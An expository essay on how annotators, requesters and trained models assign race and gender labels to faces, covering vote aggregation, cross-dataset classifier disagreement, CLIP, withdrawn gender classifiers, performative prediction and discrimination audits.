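The idea of inverse WEIRD effects also conflicts with the claim that requesters impose their categories on annotators. The more a client in a rich country controls the answers, the less a worker's own culture can affect them. Smart and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe each label as a mixture of the annotator's cultural biases, ability to recognise things, and guesses about what the requester wants, but they do not say how much each contributes. Inverse WEIRD effects seem most plausible on jobs like the one in Sofia, where the client gave annotators a list of ethnicities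 and no way of telling them apart.

Researchers could easily test whether annotators' country affects the errors they make when labelling ethnicity. They could collect portraits of Americans who have stated their own ethnicity, give them to annotators in Kenya and the United States with the same instructions, and compare the errors. Haliburton and colleagues had participants in 21 countries, but grouped them by ethnicity and did not compare countries.

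### Better recruitment or a different boss

Some researchers think requesters should choose annotators more carefully, and Denton and colleagues make a good case for this. They treat life experience as a kind of expertise, like the medical training a requester would demand from someone labelling scans. Women experience more sexual harassment online than men, and among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to recognise it as abuse. Understanding the tweets of young people involved with gangs in Chicago takes knowledge of local slang and events. On this view, annotators who already speak Black American English would not need the requester to tell them that a tweet is written in it.

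Denton and colleagues add that this expertise doesn't always follow demographic lines. They cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, in which using feminist and anti-racist activists' judgements of hate speech produced better models. A requester who only filled quotas for race and gender might have missed these activists. Denton and colleagues advise first identifying the communities that the finished model will affect most, then using that to decide which annotators to prioritise.

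But varied annotators may not make much difference if the requester merges their answers by majority vote. Suppose that a fifth of the available annotators know Baloch people well and recognise the sportsman, while everyone else gives him the same wrong label. If three annotators are drawn at random, those who recognise him will be in the majority only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). Keeping every vote would preserve the minority's answers, but the requester decides whether to do that. Even if all three annotators were Baloch, they could not record him as Baloch if the four available labels didn't include it.

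Miceli and colleagues think researchers have paid too much attention to annotators' biases, because other people decide which answers to allow, who resolves a doubt and which answer to keep. The reasons for these decisions often have little to do with the people being labelled. The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that requesters prefer categories with two options because computers handle them more easily. Annotators have the least control over a label, so blaming them for a bad one is misplaced.

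Miceli and colleagues add that so many people handle a label that it is hard to say who is responsible for it, and that companies do not record who decided what. They want each dataset to come with answers to questions such as whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning is behind the categories, and who settled disagreements. This would cost clients very little compared with the labelling itself, but they may not do it. The intern in Sofia suspected that clients prefer a supplier who doesn't ask too many questions.

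It is sometimes right for requesters to decide which label is correct. If a social media company wants to train a model on its own published rules about insults, its annotators should apply those rules and not their personal opinions. Smart and colleagues, following Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, describe two approaches. A requester can ask whether annotators consider a sentence hate speech, or can ask whether it contains features from a checklist and work out the label from those. Either can be reasonable if the requester chooses deliberately and says which approach it used. Many of the workers whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed also preferred clear instructions, and felt overwhelmed without them.

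Which side is right seems to depend on the label. When annotators judge whether a sentence is rude, the correct answer is usually among the options and the difficulty is choosing it, so hiring people who understand the language should help a great deal. When they match a face to a short list of races, the best answer may not be on the list, however well they know the person's background, so the requester's decisions matter more. Better annotators would still be useful once the list had improved, since an option for "Baloch" is useful only if some of them can recognise a Baloch person.

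This is a judgement, because the experiments so far have not varied both the labellers and what they are told. Sap et al. changed what annotators were told about a text, and Haliburton and colleagues compared different labellers doing an identical task. Before starting a large job, a requester could test both quite cheaply by giving the same few hundred portraits to two differently recruited groups, each under two sets of instructions, and counting how many merged labels change with the people and how many change with the instructions.

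## How a trained model repeats the categories

A label has little effect outside the dataset until someone trains a model on it. Smart and colleagues describe annotation as how people teach algorithms what they want automated, which in this case is social categorisation. They add that generalising is the entire purpose of machine learning. Requesters build a race classifier to categorise people no annotator has seen, so one that could only repeat the labels on its training portraits would be useless.

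A trained classifier clearly automates its annotators' judgement, but it doesn't copy them exactly. Requesters usually remove most of the annotators' disagreement, so the classifier can give a firm answer about a portrait that divided people.

### From a split vote to a firm answer

Imagine a thousand portraits like the Balochi sportsman's. As before, each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing South Asian and a 40% chance of choosing White. If one annotator labelled each portrait, about 400 would be labelled White. If three annotators voted on each, the majority would choose South Asian 64.8% of the time, so about 352 would be labelled White.

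Some requesters keep only the portraits on which all three annotators agree, because they want clear examples for training. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing South Asian and a 40% chance of choosing White, all three will choose South Asian for about 216 of 1,000 portraits (0.6³) and White for about 64 (0.4³). The requester keeps these 280 portraits, and 77% of them have the label South Asian. The filter reduces White from 40% of the answers to 23% of the labels, although no annotator has changed an answer.

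This rule also changes the mix of faces. Suppose the collection includes another thousand portraits that 98% of annotators would label alike. All three annotators agree on 94% of these (0.98³ + 0.02³), so the requester keeps 941. The disputed portraits fall from half of the collection to 23% (280 of 1,221), so the classifier will learn mostly from people who were easy to classify.

For each portrait, the classifier computes a raw score for every category on the list. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

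probability of a category = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all categories on the list)

During training, the program penalises the classifier by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. Suppose the classifier can't tell the disputed portraits apart, and gives each a probability *q* of being South Asian and 1 − *q* of being White. The average penalty is then −0.77 log *q* − 0.23 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.77. These probabilities still reflect some of the disagreement. But many programs that use a classifier take only its top answer, which for these portraits is always South Asian.

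| Stage | South Asian | White |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per portrait | 60% | 40% |
| Majority vote of three | 65% | 35% |
| Unanimous portraits only | 77% | 23% |
| Classifier's top answer | 100% | 0% |

With real portraits, the classifier would learn some features associated with the label White, such as paler skin or brighter lighting, and would label some portraits White. Its labels would still be more fixed than the annotators' opinions, because it would give the same photograph the same label every time.

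The probabilities cover only the categories on the list, so a classifier with four races can't return "Baloch", however many Balochi faces it processes. It would return a race for any image, even a photograph of a teapot, unless an earlier step in the program rejected the picture. A requester can add an "unclear" option, but has to think of it before training.

A high probability doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial tools, from Amazon and Clarifai, on 200 faces of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. Both tools got the gender right for 85% of the males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% and 97% of the other males. For sensitive uses, Amazon advises relying on answers with at least 99% confidence. About 5% of the answers for males with Down syndrome met that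 threshold but were wrong, though that is only about five pictures per tool. Rondina and colleagues attribute such failures to the companies' training data.

Requesters can preserve more of the disagreement by training on the votes themselves. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on majority labels with classifiers trained on the share of annotators who chose each answer. The three datasets contained sentence pairs, polite and impolite text, and pictures of objects and animals. The classifiers trained on shares predicted the annotators' actual split with an average error 32% smaller, on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. They were just as accurate on two of the datasets and more accurate on the third (55.3% against 51.8%).

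Identity datasets rarely have more than a few votes per face, so the share of votes for each category is a crude estimate. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that, for pictures of objects with only a few votes each, models did better when trained on the individual votes in turn than when trained on the shares.

Neither study used identity labels, but the methods should carry over to portraits if requesters keep the annotators' votes. On the thousand disputed portraits, a classifier trained this way would give "South Asian" a probability of about 60%. That would help an auditor who looks at the probabilities, but the sportsman would still get the same label if the program takes only the top answer.

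### Four datasets with the same four races

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu tested whether classifiers learn a dataset's way of sorting people. They reasoned that a classifier trained on a dataset's labels will approximate the annotators' rules, even if nobody wrote those rules down. If two classifiers disagree about a face, their datasets probably treat such faces differently.

Khan and Fu chose four face datasets that researchers use to study fairness: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have the categories White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names. FairFace separates East Asian and Southeast Asian, which they merged. They trained a separate classifier on 80% of each dataset, using the same kind of neural network, then measured how often each classifier's predictions matched the labels in all four.

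| Training dataset | People in it | Accuracy on its own held-back faces | Average accuracy on the other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| BFW | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |

On average, every classifier matched the labels in other datasets less often than the labels in the dataset it was trained on. The classifiers still matched far more often than random guessing among four races would, so the datasets have a good deal in common in how they label race.

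Different ideas of race don't explain the whole drop. FairFace seems to be a harder dataset, since the other three classifiers matched only 64%, 64% and 75% of its labels, and even the classifier trained on FairFace did slightly better on RFW. BFW has only 800 people, so many faces in the other datasets probably resembled no one its classifier was trained on.

Khan and Fu ran a second experiment to test whether the classifiers disagreed because the datasets' rules conflict or because some faces were unfamiliar. They split each dataset into three non-overlapping parts and trained a classifier on each part. If unfamiliar faces were the main cause, these classifiers should agree less than the original four, because each had only a third of the data. On average they agreed slightly more, by 0.02 to 0.07 in kappa, which Khan and Fu take as evidence that the rules conflict. This evidence is suggestive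 but not strong, because the differences are small, the classifiers trained on parts of LAOFIW agreed less than the original four, and parts of one collection share its sources and photographic style as well as its annotators' ideas.

They then asked whether the classifiers disagreed about particular photographs or particular people. BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person. If 25 photographs of a man each receive four predictions and 90 of the 100 predictions are "White", his consistency score is 0.9. Khan and Fu found that the classifiers disagreed about some people across many of their photographs, whereas random disagreement would have given most people a few odd predictions each. A better photograph would therefore not give a man like the sportsman a clearer answer.

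The disagreement also depended on the category. Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Surprisingly, White was the least stable category, even though earlier face collections consisted mostly of white people. Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets hold a fairly wide range of White and South Asian faces but only a narrow range of Black and Asian ones, which would make agreement on the latter two categories easier.

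To check this, they collected faces from eight ethnic groups by hand, choosing two groups that live far apart for each race. If a racial category applied equally to everyone from a region, the classifiers should agree to about the same degree on both groups.

| Race that geography suggests | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| White | Icelandic, 0.94 (27 faces) | Sardinian, 0.49 (36 faces) |
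| East Asian | Korean, 0.96 (34 faces) | Filipino, 0.47 (32 faces) |
| Black | Gambian, 0.89 (46 faces) | Ethiopian, 0.58 (49 faces) |
| South Asian | Bengali, 0.70 (47 faces) | Balochi, 0.35 (27 faces) |

Khan and Fu conclude from this pattern that the categories encode stereotypes. All four classifiers seem to have learned a typical look for each race, and they give conflicting labels to people from the same region who lack it. Among people labelled White, for example, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those with blond hair. Khan and Fu explain the Ethiopian result by noting that most people of African descent in the United States have roots in West or Central Africa. If the photographs come disproportionately from the United States, East Africans would be rare in them.

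The samples are very small, and one face makes up almost 4% of the Balochi group. A different 27 faces could give a noticeably different kappa, so the gap between Sardinians and Filipinos is weak evidence of a real difference. The gaps within the four pairs are much larger, from 0.31 to 0.49, and a few unusual pictures are unlikely to explain all of them. A bigger concern is that Khan and Fu took the faces from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and travel photographers, and these sources may differ from group to group. They also tested only two groups per race.

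The classifiers' disagreement is better established than its cause. The datasets record race but not ethnicity, so Khan and Fu couldn't count how many Ethiopian or Balochi faces each one contains. The classifiers might disagree because their training data contained no such faces, or because it contained many and annotators had disagreed about how to label them. Collecting more Balochi faces would fix the first problem but not the second.

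These results partly support the premise. Each classifier learned to sort people roughly as its annotators had, and it sorted new people the same way. But four classifiers that used the same four races sorted people somewhat differently, so each automates its own dataset's version of a category rather than one that society as a whole agrees on. Whether a website treats the sportsman as South Asian or White may depend on which dataset its supplier downloaded.

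### Models in place of annotators

By 2025, researchers were also using models to label the data that other models learn from. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, on a scale that no team of annotators could match. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with their accompanying text, and developers have trained many image models on it. It came without labels for the people in its pictures, so nobody could say with much precision who was in it.

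A detection program found the people, and the team dropped those who appeared too small to label reliably, which left about 200 million. Three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, then labelled the apparent gender of a sample of three million as "male", "female", "mixed" (for a crop with both) or "unclear". The team kept only cases on which all three models agreed, and chose 25,000 for each label. "Mixed" was so rare that they had to use a stronger model and accept about 6,000 cases on which only two of three agreed. They trained a classifier on these examples and used it to label everyone.

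For race, the team also searched the captions for words, such as country names, linked to seven categories, and drew a million people for each category. A person became a training example only if all three models assigned the same race and it matched the word in the caption. This kept 33.5% of the million people whose captions suggested Black and 2.7% of the million whose captions suggested Latino. Many of the people rejected from the Latino group were probably not Latino by anyone's standard, since a caption with the word "Mexico" may well accompany a picture of tourists. The rest were people whom at least one model had trouble classifying. The team also collected 16,676 pictures on which the models had disagreed with each other and with the caption, and left them out of training.

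The team started from the United Nations' list of regions, which puts Iran in Southern Asia, but moved Iran to the Middle Eastern category. They kept Pakistan in the South Asian category, removed Afghanistan altogether, and acknowledge that these choices are subjective. The Balochi sportsman could therefore only become an example of a South Asian man if his picture's caption mentioned Pakistan, or of a Middle Eastern man if it mentioned Iran. If the three models disagreed about him, as Khan and Fu's classifiers did about many Balochi faces, he would not be used as an example at all.

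The classifier matched the agreed label for 87% of the test pictures. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team drew the test pictures from the same pool of unanimous cases. Latino was one of the classifier's best categories, although it had the fewest unanimous cases, because the team had already excluded the disputed faces that would have made it difficult.

A fairer test used 648 pictures that two people labelled independently. They agreed with each other on race at a kappa of 0.654, and with the classifier almost as closely, at 0.638 on average. The two people disagreed most about White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and about East Asian and Southeast Asian ones, and the classifier disagreed with them in much the same pattern. Gemini came a little less close to human agreement on the generated portraits that Mucher and colleagues tested.

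A model's label therefore records how people perceive race about as well as another person's label does. But agreement of 0.65 between two people is a low standard, and the check covered only about one picture for every 300,000 people the classifier labelled. Girrbach and colleagues warn that the process could turn passing human biases into "a seemingly objective ground truth" for future systems. They release the identity labels only on request and for research, and say that the labels describe people's appearance, not who they are.

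Their procedure is an important improvement on the usual one. They told the three models to name a race only if they were sure, and trained the classifier to return "unclear". It did so for more than half of the 200 million people, whereas a classifier without that option would have assigned a race to all of them.

### Gender in captions and in models

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to study where a model's biases come from. For each of about 2,600 words for roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they found the pictures that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions. They measured the word's co-occurrence with gender as the share of these pictures that showed women.

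Girrbach and colleagues compared it with two kinds of model. The first, CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learns to match pictures with captions. They used versions trained on LAION-400M and measured whether each word matched pictures of women or men more closely. The second, Stable Diffusion, generates pictures from text. They generated 100 pictures for each word and counted the women.

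In both models, gender bias in the captions accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in gender bias between words, based on a straight line through the points. If "sailor" leans further towards men than "client" does in the captions, it will usually lean further towards men in the model too. The percentage is not the share of the models' pictures that are biased.

The result is good evidence that these models pick up the pattern in their data, though nobody retrained a model on different data to see whether its bias changed. The Stable Diffusion versions learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the team expected to be similar to the one it measured. One of the three models that helped to label gender in the data also labelled gender in the generated pictures, so any systematic error it makes could make the data and the pictures look more alike than they are.

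The same test on race was inconclusive, because too few captions paired the chosen words with people who weren't white. But in simpler counts, people whom the classifier had labelled Middle Eastern appeared in pictures whose captions contained words about crime, such as "thief" and "inmate", about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as often. Both groups were a small share of the collection. White was the most common label, applied to about four times as many people as Black, the next most common.

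Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million web addresses from the dataset and recovered 79,902 usable faces. They labelled every face with two existing tools, FairFace and DeepFace. Both tools classified 50 to 60% of the faces as White. Both also classified most faces as male, but the share was 57 to 61% with FairFace and over 70% with DeepFace. FairFace classified more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did.

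With a sample this large, the sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, but the choice of tool changed the measured share of men by around ten points. Counting more faces would reduce the sampling error but would not make such figures more accurate, because most of the error comes from the labels.

The size of the White majority is uncertain for the same reason. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite accuracy figures for FairFace of 93.7% on White faces and 75.4% on others. If all the errors on other faces come from labelling them White, as the two-way comparison in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* implies, then when the classifier labels 50 to 60% of people White, annotators would label only about 37 to 51% White. White would still clearly be the largest group. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled about 28% of people in the smaller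 collection White, or 56% or slightly more after excluding the "unclear" cases. This similar majority from a different method makes the general finding fairly reliable.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues accept that the tools' ready-made labels limit what the study can find, and recommend checking the results against how people describe themselves.

### Learning the categories from captions

CLIP complicates Smart and colleagues' claim that human labelling is an inescapable requirement of AI. It learned from pictures and text already on the web, so no requester wrote a list of races for it and no annotator applied one. OpenAI still found that it could sort the FairFace portraits by gender and race. It matched the annotators' gender label for over 95% of faces in every racial category. On race, it matched 58% of the faces that annotators had called White and 91% of the others. When OpenAI trained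 a simple classifier on top of CLIP with FairFace's labels, the figure for White rose to 93%, so CLIP had already picked up most of the visual information needed to match that label.

This is a strong objection to the idea that paid annotation is what teaches models to categorise people, but a weaker one to the broader premise, because people wrote the captions. Someone who posts a picture with the words "Pakistani fast bowler" has categorised the bowler, usually without asking him. Unlike a paid annotator, the writer chose the words freely, in whatever sense people around them use those words.

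Free choice doesn't make the categories fairer. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP on faces that blend two races and found that it tended to follow the "one-drop rule", an old American practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. The students in Freeman and colleagues' clothing experiments leaned the same way when they called most ambiguous faces Black. No annotator had taught CLIP this rule, and a requester would be unlikely to write it into the instructions.

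People supply categories again when they use a trained model. To classify a picture with CLIP, a developer types in possible labels, and the model picks the one that fits best. OpenAI's researchers tried this on 10,000 FairFace portraits, using a list of races and genders plus words such as "criminal", "thief" and "gorilla". The model put about 14% of the faces labelled Black into a non-human category, and 35% of children aged three to nine into either a criminal or a non-human category. When the researchers added "child" to the list and ran the same model on the same photographs, the figure for these children fell to 4.3%, while the figures for adults hardly changed.

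The person who writes the options still has a great deal of influence over the answer, as the client did in Sofia, but that person can now be any developer with a few minutes. The researchers noted that whatever categories a developer invents, "the model will provide some result".

Tests of trained models can also use fixed lists of categories. *FaceXBench* (2025) is a set of multiple-choice questions that tests how well general-purpose models understand faces. One sample question asks for the race of the person in a picture and offers Black, Indian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern. Some of the other questions about a single face include "Other", but none of the samples offers "cannot tell". A model that declined to guess the person's race would score lower than one that guessed "Indian". Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to train their models to guess.

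Trained models categorise people whom no annotator has seen, using categories that other people supplied. But a general-purpose model can learn those categories from the public's captions, and its users can then choose among them or add their own. This is a small improvement for a Baloch sportsman, because a developer could add "Baloch" to the list, which nobody can do with a finished four-race classifier. How well the model would then classify him depends on how many captions mention Baloch people and what the pictures show. If most show men in turbans and embroidered clothes, the model may still put a man in a football shirt in another category.

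## Whether automated labels hold categories still

A model that puts the sportsman in the wrong category today could put him in a better one after an update. Smart and colleagues worry that updates come too rarely, so AI systems keep categories fixed while the people in them change. Their concern combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- **A deployed model keeps its categories until its owner changes them.** Records of what the same service offered at different dates could show this.
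- **People adapt to the model.** This needs evidence that people changed how they look, act or describe themselves because of how a model classified them.
- **Society's categories therefore change more slowly.** This needs a comparison over several years, for example between similar countries or websites with and without automated labelling.

A model's categories could stay fixed for a decade while everyone ignored them. People could also respond to a model by rejecting its categories, which might speed up change.

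### Gender labels that stayed and gender labels that went

The claim that automated labels keep categories fixed is almost true by definition, because a classifier with four possible answers has those four until somebody replaces it. It is less obvious how long owners leave the categories unchanged, and whether a change that users can see reaches the rest of the system.

*Programming Violence Under a Progressive Surface* (Bivens, 2016) describes how Facebook recorded gender. In 2004, a profile had an optional gender field with two choices, and the database stored 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. Facebook later put the field on its sign-up page and made it compulsory, still with two choices. In February 2014 it added 56 options to the profile page, including "agender" and "non-binary", and by February 2015 users with US English settings could type in their own.

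Bivens used a Facebook query tool to check how the database recorded people who had chosen the new gender options. The recorded gender depended on the pronoun they had picked. Someone who chose "gender questioning" and "she" was recorded as female, and someone who chose "they" had no recorded gender. New users still had to select male or female at sign-up before they could reach the longer list.

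Facebook must have stored "gender questioning" somewhere, since it appeared on the profile, but the field that other software could read had the same three values as in 2004. Bivens thinks Facebook did this because advertisers wanted binary data. That is plausible, but the queries show only what the software returned, not Facebook's reasons. The queries are also a decade old, and the database may have changed since.

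Users chose their own gender in this case, so it involved no annotators or classifier. It still matters for label lists because a classifier trained on that gender field would have learned two genders, although users had 58 to choose from.

Google and Microsoft are counter-examples. In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service, which tags the contents of pictures for other companies' software, replaced the tags "man" and "woman" with "person". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, Google's reason was that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. Google had not offered a dedicated gender classifier, so it gave up less than Microsoft did two years later.

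Microsoft's Face service predicted gender, age and emotion, and features such as makeup and facial hair. In June 2022 the company stopped offering these predictions to new customers and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains that customers could misuse the predictions to stereotype people or deny them services. The company planned to keep using them in its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. Microsoft's current documentation lists gender and emotion as retired, but customers with a "responsible use case" can still request the others, including age.

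In 2026, Amazon's Rekognition service still predicts a gender for each face, according to AWS's *FaceDetail* documentation, and the sample response in AWS's *detect-faces* gives "Male" with 99.6% confidence. AWS tells developers that the prediction is binary, is based on how a face looks in one image, and should not be used to determine anyone's gender identity. Its example is a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the model might label female. Amazon recommends the feature for statistics about groups, but developers who ignore this advice still get a prediction for each individual.

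Annotators may still label a category after a company withdraws it from a product. Google's *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations* (2021) introduced a dataset of 100,000 images for fairness research, with labels for "perceived gender presentation". This is compatible with the company's position in 2020, since a picture can show how someone presents. The withdrawal also lasts only if the company applies it to each new labelling model, and Google Cloud released one in August 2024.

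So owners do sometimes change their categories, and two owners can respond differently to the same pressure. Microsoft no longer sells predictions that a website could use to sort its visitors into men and women, but Amazon does.

### People who test their faces on a classifier

The most direct evidence that people adapt comes from transgender people who want to pass, meaning to be perceived as the gender they identify as. In *Exploring a Makeup Support System for Transgender Passing*, Chong and colleagues (2021) designed a prototype that applies virtual makeup to a user's face and scores the result with a gender classifier. They discussed it with 15 transgender people recruited through a gender clinic in Tokyo.

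Six of the 15 participants had already tested themselves on gender classifiers, including Microsoft's Face service. Chong and colleagues concluded that a system like theirs could help with passing in the right context and under strict conditions.

This is good evidence that some people consult classifiers about their own faces, but it doesn't show how many do, because patients of a gender clinic probably care more than most people about how strangers see them. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers changed anyone. People can test their faces without altering them in response to the score. The participants also wanted to convince other people, so a classifier may have given them much the same help as a mirror or a frank friend. To find out whether classifiers change people, researchers would have to compare people who used one with similar people who did not.

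Suppose a woman adjusts her makeup until a classifier labels her "female". This differs from an ordinary looping effect, in which the category can change too. When patients with multiple personality began to show more personalities, psychiatrists revised their account of the condition. The woman has changed, but the classifier will perform the same calculation on her next photograph. If a hundred thousand women did the same, the boundary between "male" and "female" would not move unless somebody retrained the model on their pictures.

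Some people can't get a correct label however they change their appearance. VentureBeat reports a University of Colorado Boulder study in which commercial services misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time, and people with no gender identity every time. Makeup could in principle change the result for a trans man, but both possible labels are wrong for someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

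When Microsoft retired its gender classifier, it protected people from classification they had not asked for, but it also took away a tool that some transgender people had chosen to use.

The Balochi sportsman can't adapt to a classifier he has never heard of, but the classifier can still affect what people record about him if they see its answer first.

### Models that change their own training data

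Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions affect the thing they predict. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without the customer knowing about the prediction, and the bank may later train a new model on defaults that the old one helped to cause.

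In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for the model with the smallest average error on data that the model itself does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using it. A model θ* is performatively stable if:

θ* = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ*)

If the owner uses the model, collects the resulting data and retrains the model on them, the result is the same model. In this exact sense, a model can stay the same even though its owner keeps updating it.

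One of their examples is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast rises above 50%. A forecast of 60% raises the chance to 62%. Retraining then gives a forecast of 62%, which raises the chance to 62.4%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the chance both settle at 62.5%.

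Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that learn continuously from incoming data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-fulfilling predictions and predictions that make themselves wrong.

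None of this work is about racial categories, so applying it to the sportsman is only an illustration. Suppose a requester retrains a race classifier every year on new portraits of men like him, with one annotator labelling each portrait. The annotators see the current model's top answer. A fifth accept it, and the rest decide for themselves, with 60% choosing South Asian and 40% White.

| Current model's answer | Share of new labels that are South Asian | Retrained model's answer |
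|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) | South Asian |
| White | 48% (0.8 × 0.6) | White |

Both models are stable, so the sportsman's label depends on which one the requester happened to start with.

Suppose that after some years only 40% of the annotators who decide for themselves choose South Asian. If the current model suggests South Asian, 52% of the new labels will still be South Asian (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), and retraining will not change the model's answer. The answer would switch only once independent support for South Asian fell below 37.5%, compared with 50% without the suggestions.

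In this example, retraining is meant to keep the model up to date, but it preserves an answer that most independent annotators reject. The requester could avoid this by hiding the model's answer from annotators. Requesters do sometimes let a model influence its own labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo, for instance, used their first model to decide which FairFace labels to check again, though they checked those labels by hand. The figure of a fifth is invented, so a requester would have to measure how often people accept a suggestion.

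The example also departs from the theory because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever anyone uses it. This assumption excludes changes in opinion unrelated to the model, but social categories change for many other reasons.

### Evidence about society as a whole

A model could keep assigning old labels without slowing changes to categories outside the company that uses it. Smart and colleagues cite no comparison of how categories change with and without automated labelling, and neither do the works closest to their argument.

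Santo (2024), in *Facing Identity*, a review of research on face-based AI, finds much work on surveillance but far less on how these technologies affect what people think a face reveals about identity. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) coined the term "auto-essentialization" for the use of automated systems to reinscribe colonial ideas of racial and gender difference. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, set out the criticism that gender prediction reinforces an idea of gender as binary, static and visible in a face or name. These arguments concern what classifiers assume, and the public may or may not come to share those assumptions. Love (2026), in *The algorithmic other*, also relies on theoretical synthesis and case analysis, and proposes ethnography and comparison between countries for future research.

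Some historical cases count against the strong claim that software stops categories from changing. When the United States legalised same-sex marriage, most databases allowed a marriage only between a man and a woman, so they had to be redesigned. New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People* describes this redesign, which people called "Y2gay". Facebook likewise gave its users 56 new words for gender while leaving the stored field as it was.

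These cases don't rule out the weaker claim that software slows change. Marriage law might have changed sooner without the databases, though this seems unlikely, and nobody can tell from a single history.

Microsoft's withdrawal of its gender predictions offers one possible test. Websites that relied on them had to stop by a date the company chose for reasons unrelated to any particular site. Researchers could compare changes in how users of those sites described their gender with changes on similar sites that relied on Amazon. They would need to know which sites used which service, and some of Microsoft's customers may have switched to a rival. Even a clear result would cover only a few years, and categories such as race often take decades to change.

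### Who can make the update

Human institutions also use rigid categories, and those in software may be less rigid. The US government left its list of races unchanged from 1997 to 2024, whereas Facebook added 56 genders in a single release and Google replaced "man" and "woman" on the day it announced the change. If the only worry is that categories lag behind social change, it might be better to trust a company to update them than a government.

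But the owner decides whether to make that update. Americans who wanted a Middle Eastern category could send comments to OMB, but people whom Amazon's model classifies have no comparable procedure. A service's customers have some influence because they can leave, but they may want the categories that the people in the pictures object to. AI Business' *Google to remove gender labels from image recognition tool* (2021) reports a developer's prediction that companies would switch to other services. Owners can also update only part of a system. Facebook's programmers changed the gender menu but not the stored gender field, though they could have changed both.

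Once a model is public, even its makers can't update every copy. UniFace's *Attributes* describes a free software library that includes FairFace, with its race categories, and a binary gender model of only 8 megabytes. If Kärkkäinen and Joo, who made FairFace, released better race categories, the copies already on other people's computers would keep using the old ones. Luccioni and Crawford likewise found that few newer models used the cleaned version of ImageNet.

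An owner's decision matters more when its predictions can do more to change what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review a measure of this influence called performative power. They distinguish learning, in which a model fits people as they are, from steering, in which it changes them. The coin example shows why an owner might prefer to steer. A forecaster who retrains until the forecast stops changing ends up at 62.5%. Forecasting 66.7% gives the smallest overall error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. An owner with enough influence could therefore make its classifier look more accurate by making people fit its categories better.

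## Measuring discrimination with identity labels

The main objection to requesters giving up identity labels, even if the labels help to fix categories in place, is that nobody could then count how often AI systems, and the institutions that use them, treat some groups worse than others.

Researchers tested FaceReader, a commercial program that measures facial movements, on the computer-generated faces in *SynPAIN*. It failed to find a face in 4.2% of the 10,710 pictures. Without identity labels, the team could have calculated only this overall rate and would have missed the large differences between groups. Using the race label on each picture, they found that the program failed on 11.4% of the Black faces and 1.0% of the White ones. When they also used the gender labels, the rates ranged from 0.1% for White women to 18.8% for Black men.

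FaceReader can fail in this way without data on anyone's race, so removing race from a system's data doesn't prevent discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve note that the law mostly treats leaving out race as non-discriminatory, although automated decisions made this way have often been just as discriminatory as the ones they replaced. They add that a company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it risks lawsuits, which gives companies a reason not to look for it.

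Auditors who want to measure discrimination may not have the demographic data they need. According to Dong and Wang, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting such data, to keep malicious lenders from using it. France collects no racial statistics, and researchers there have used parents' country of origin as a substitute.

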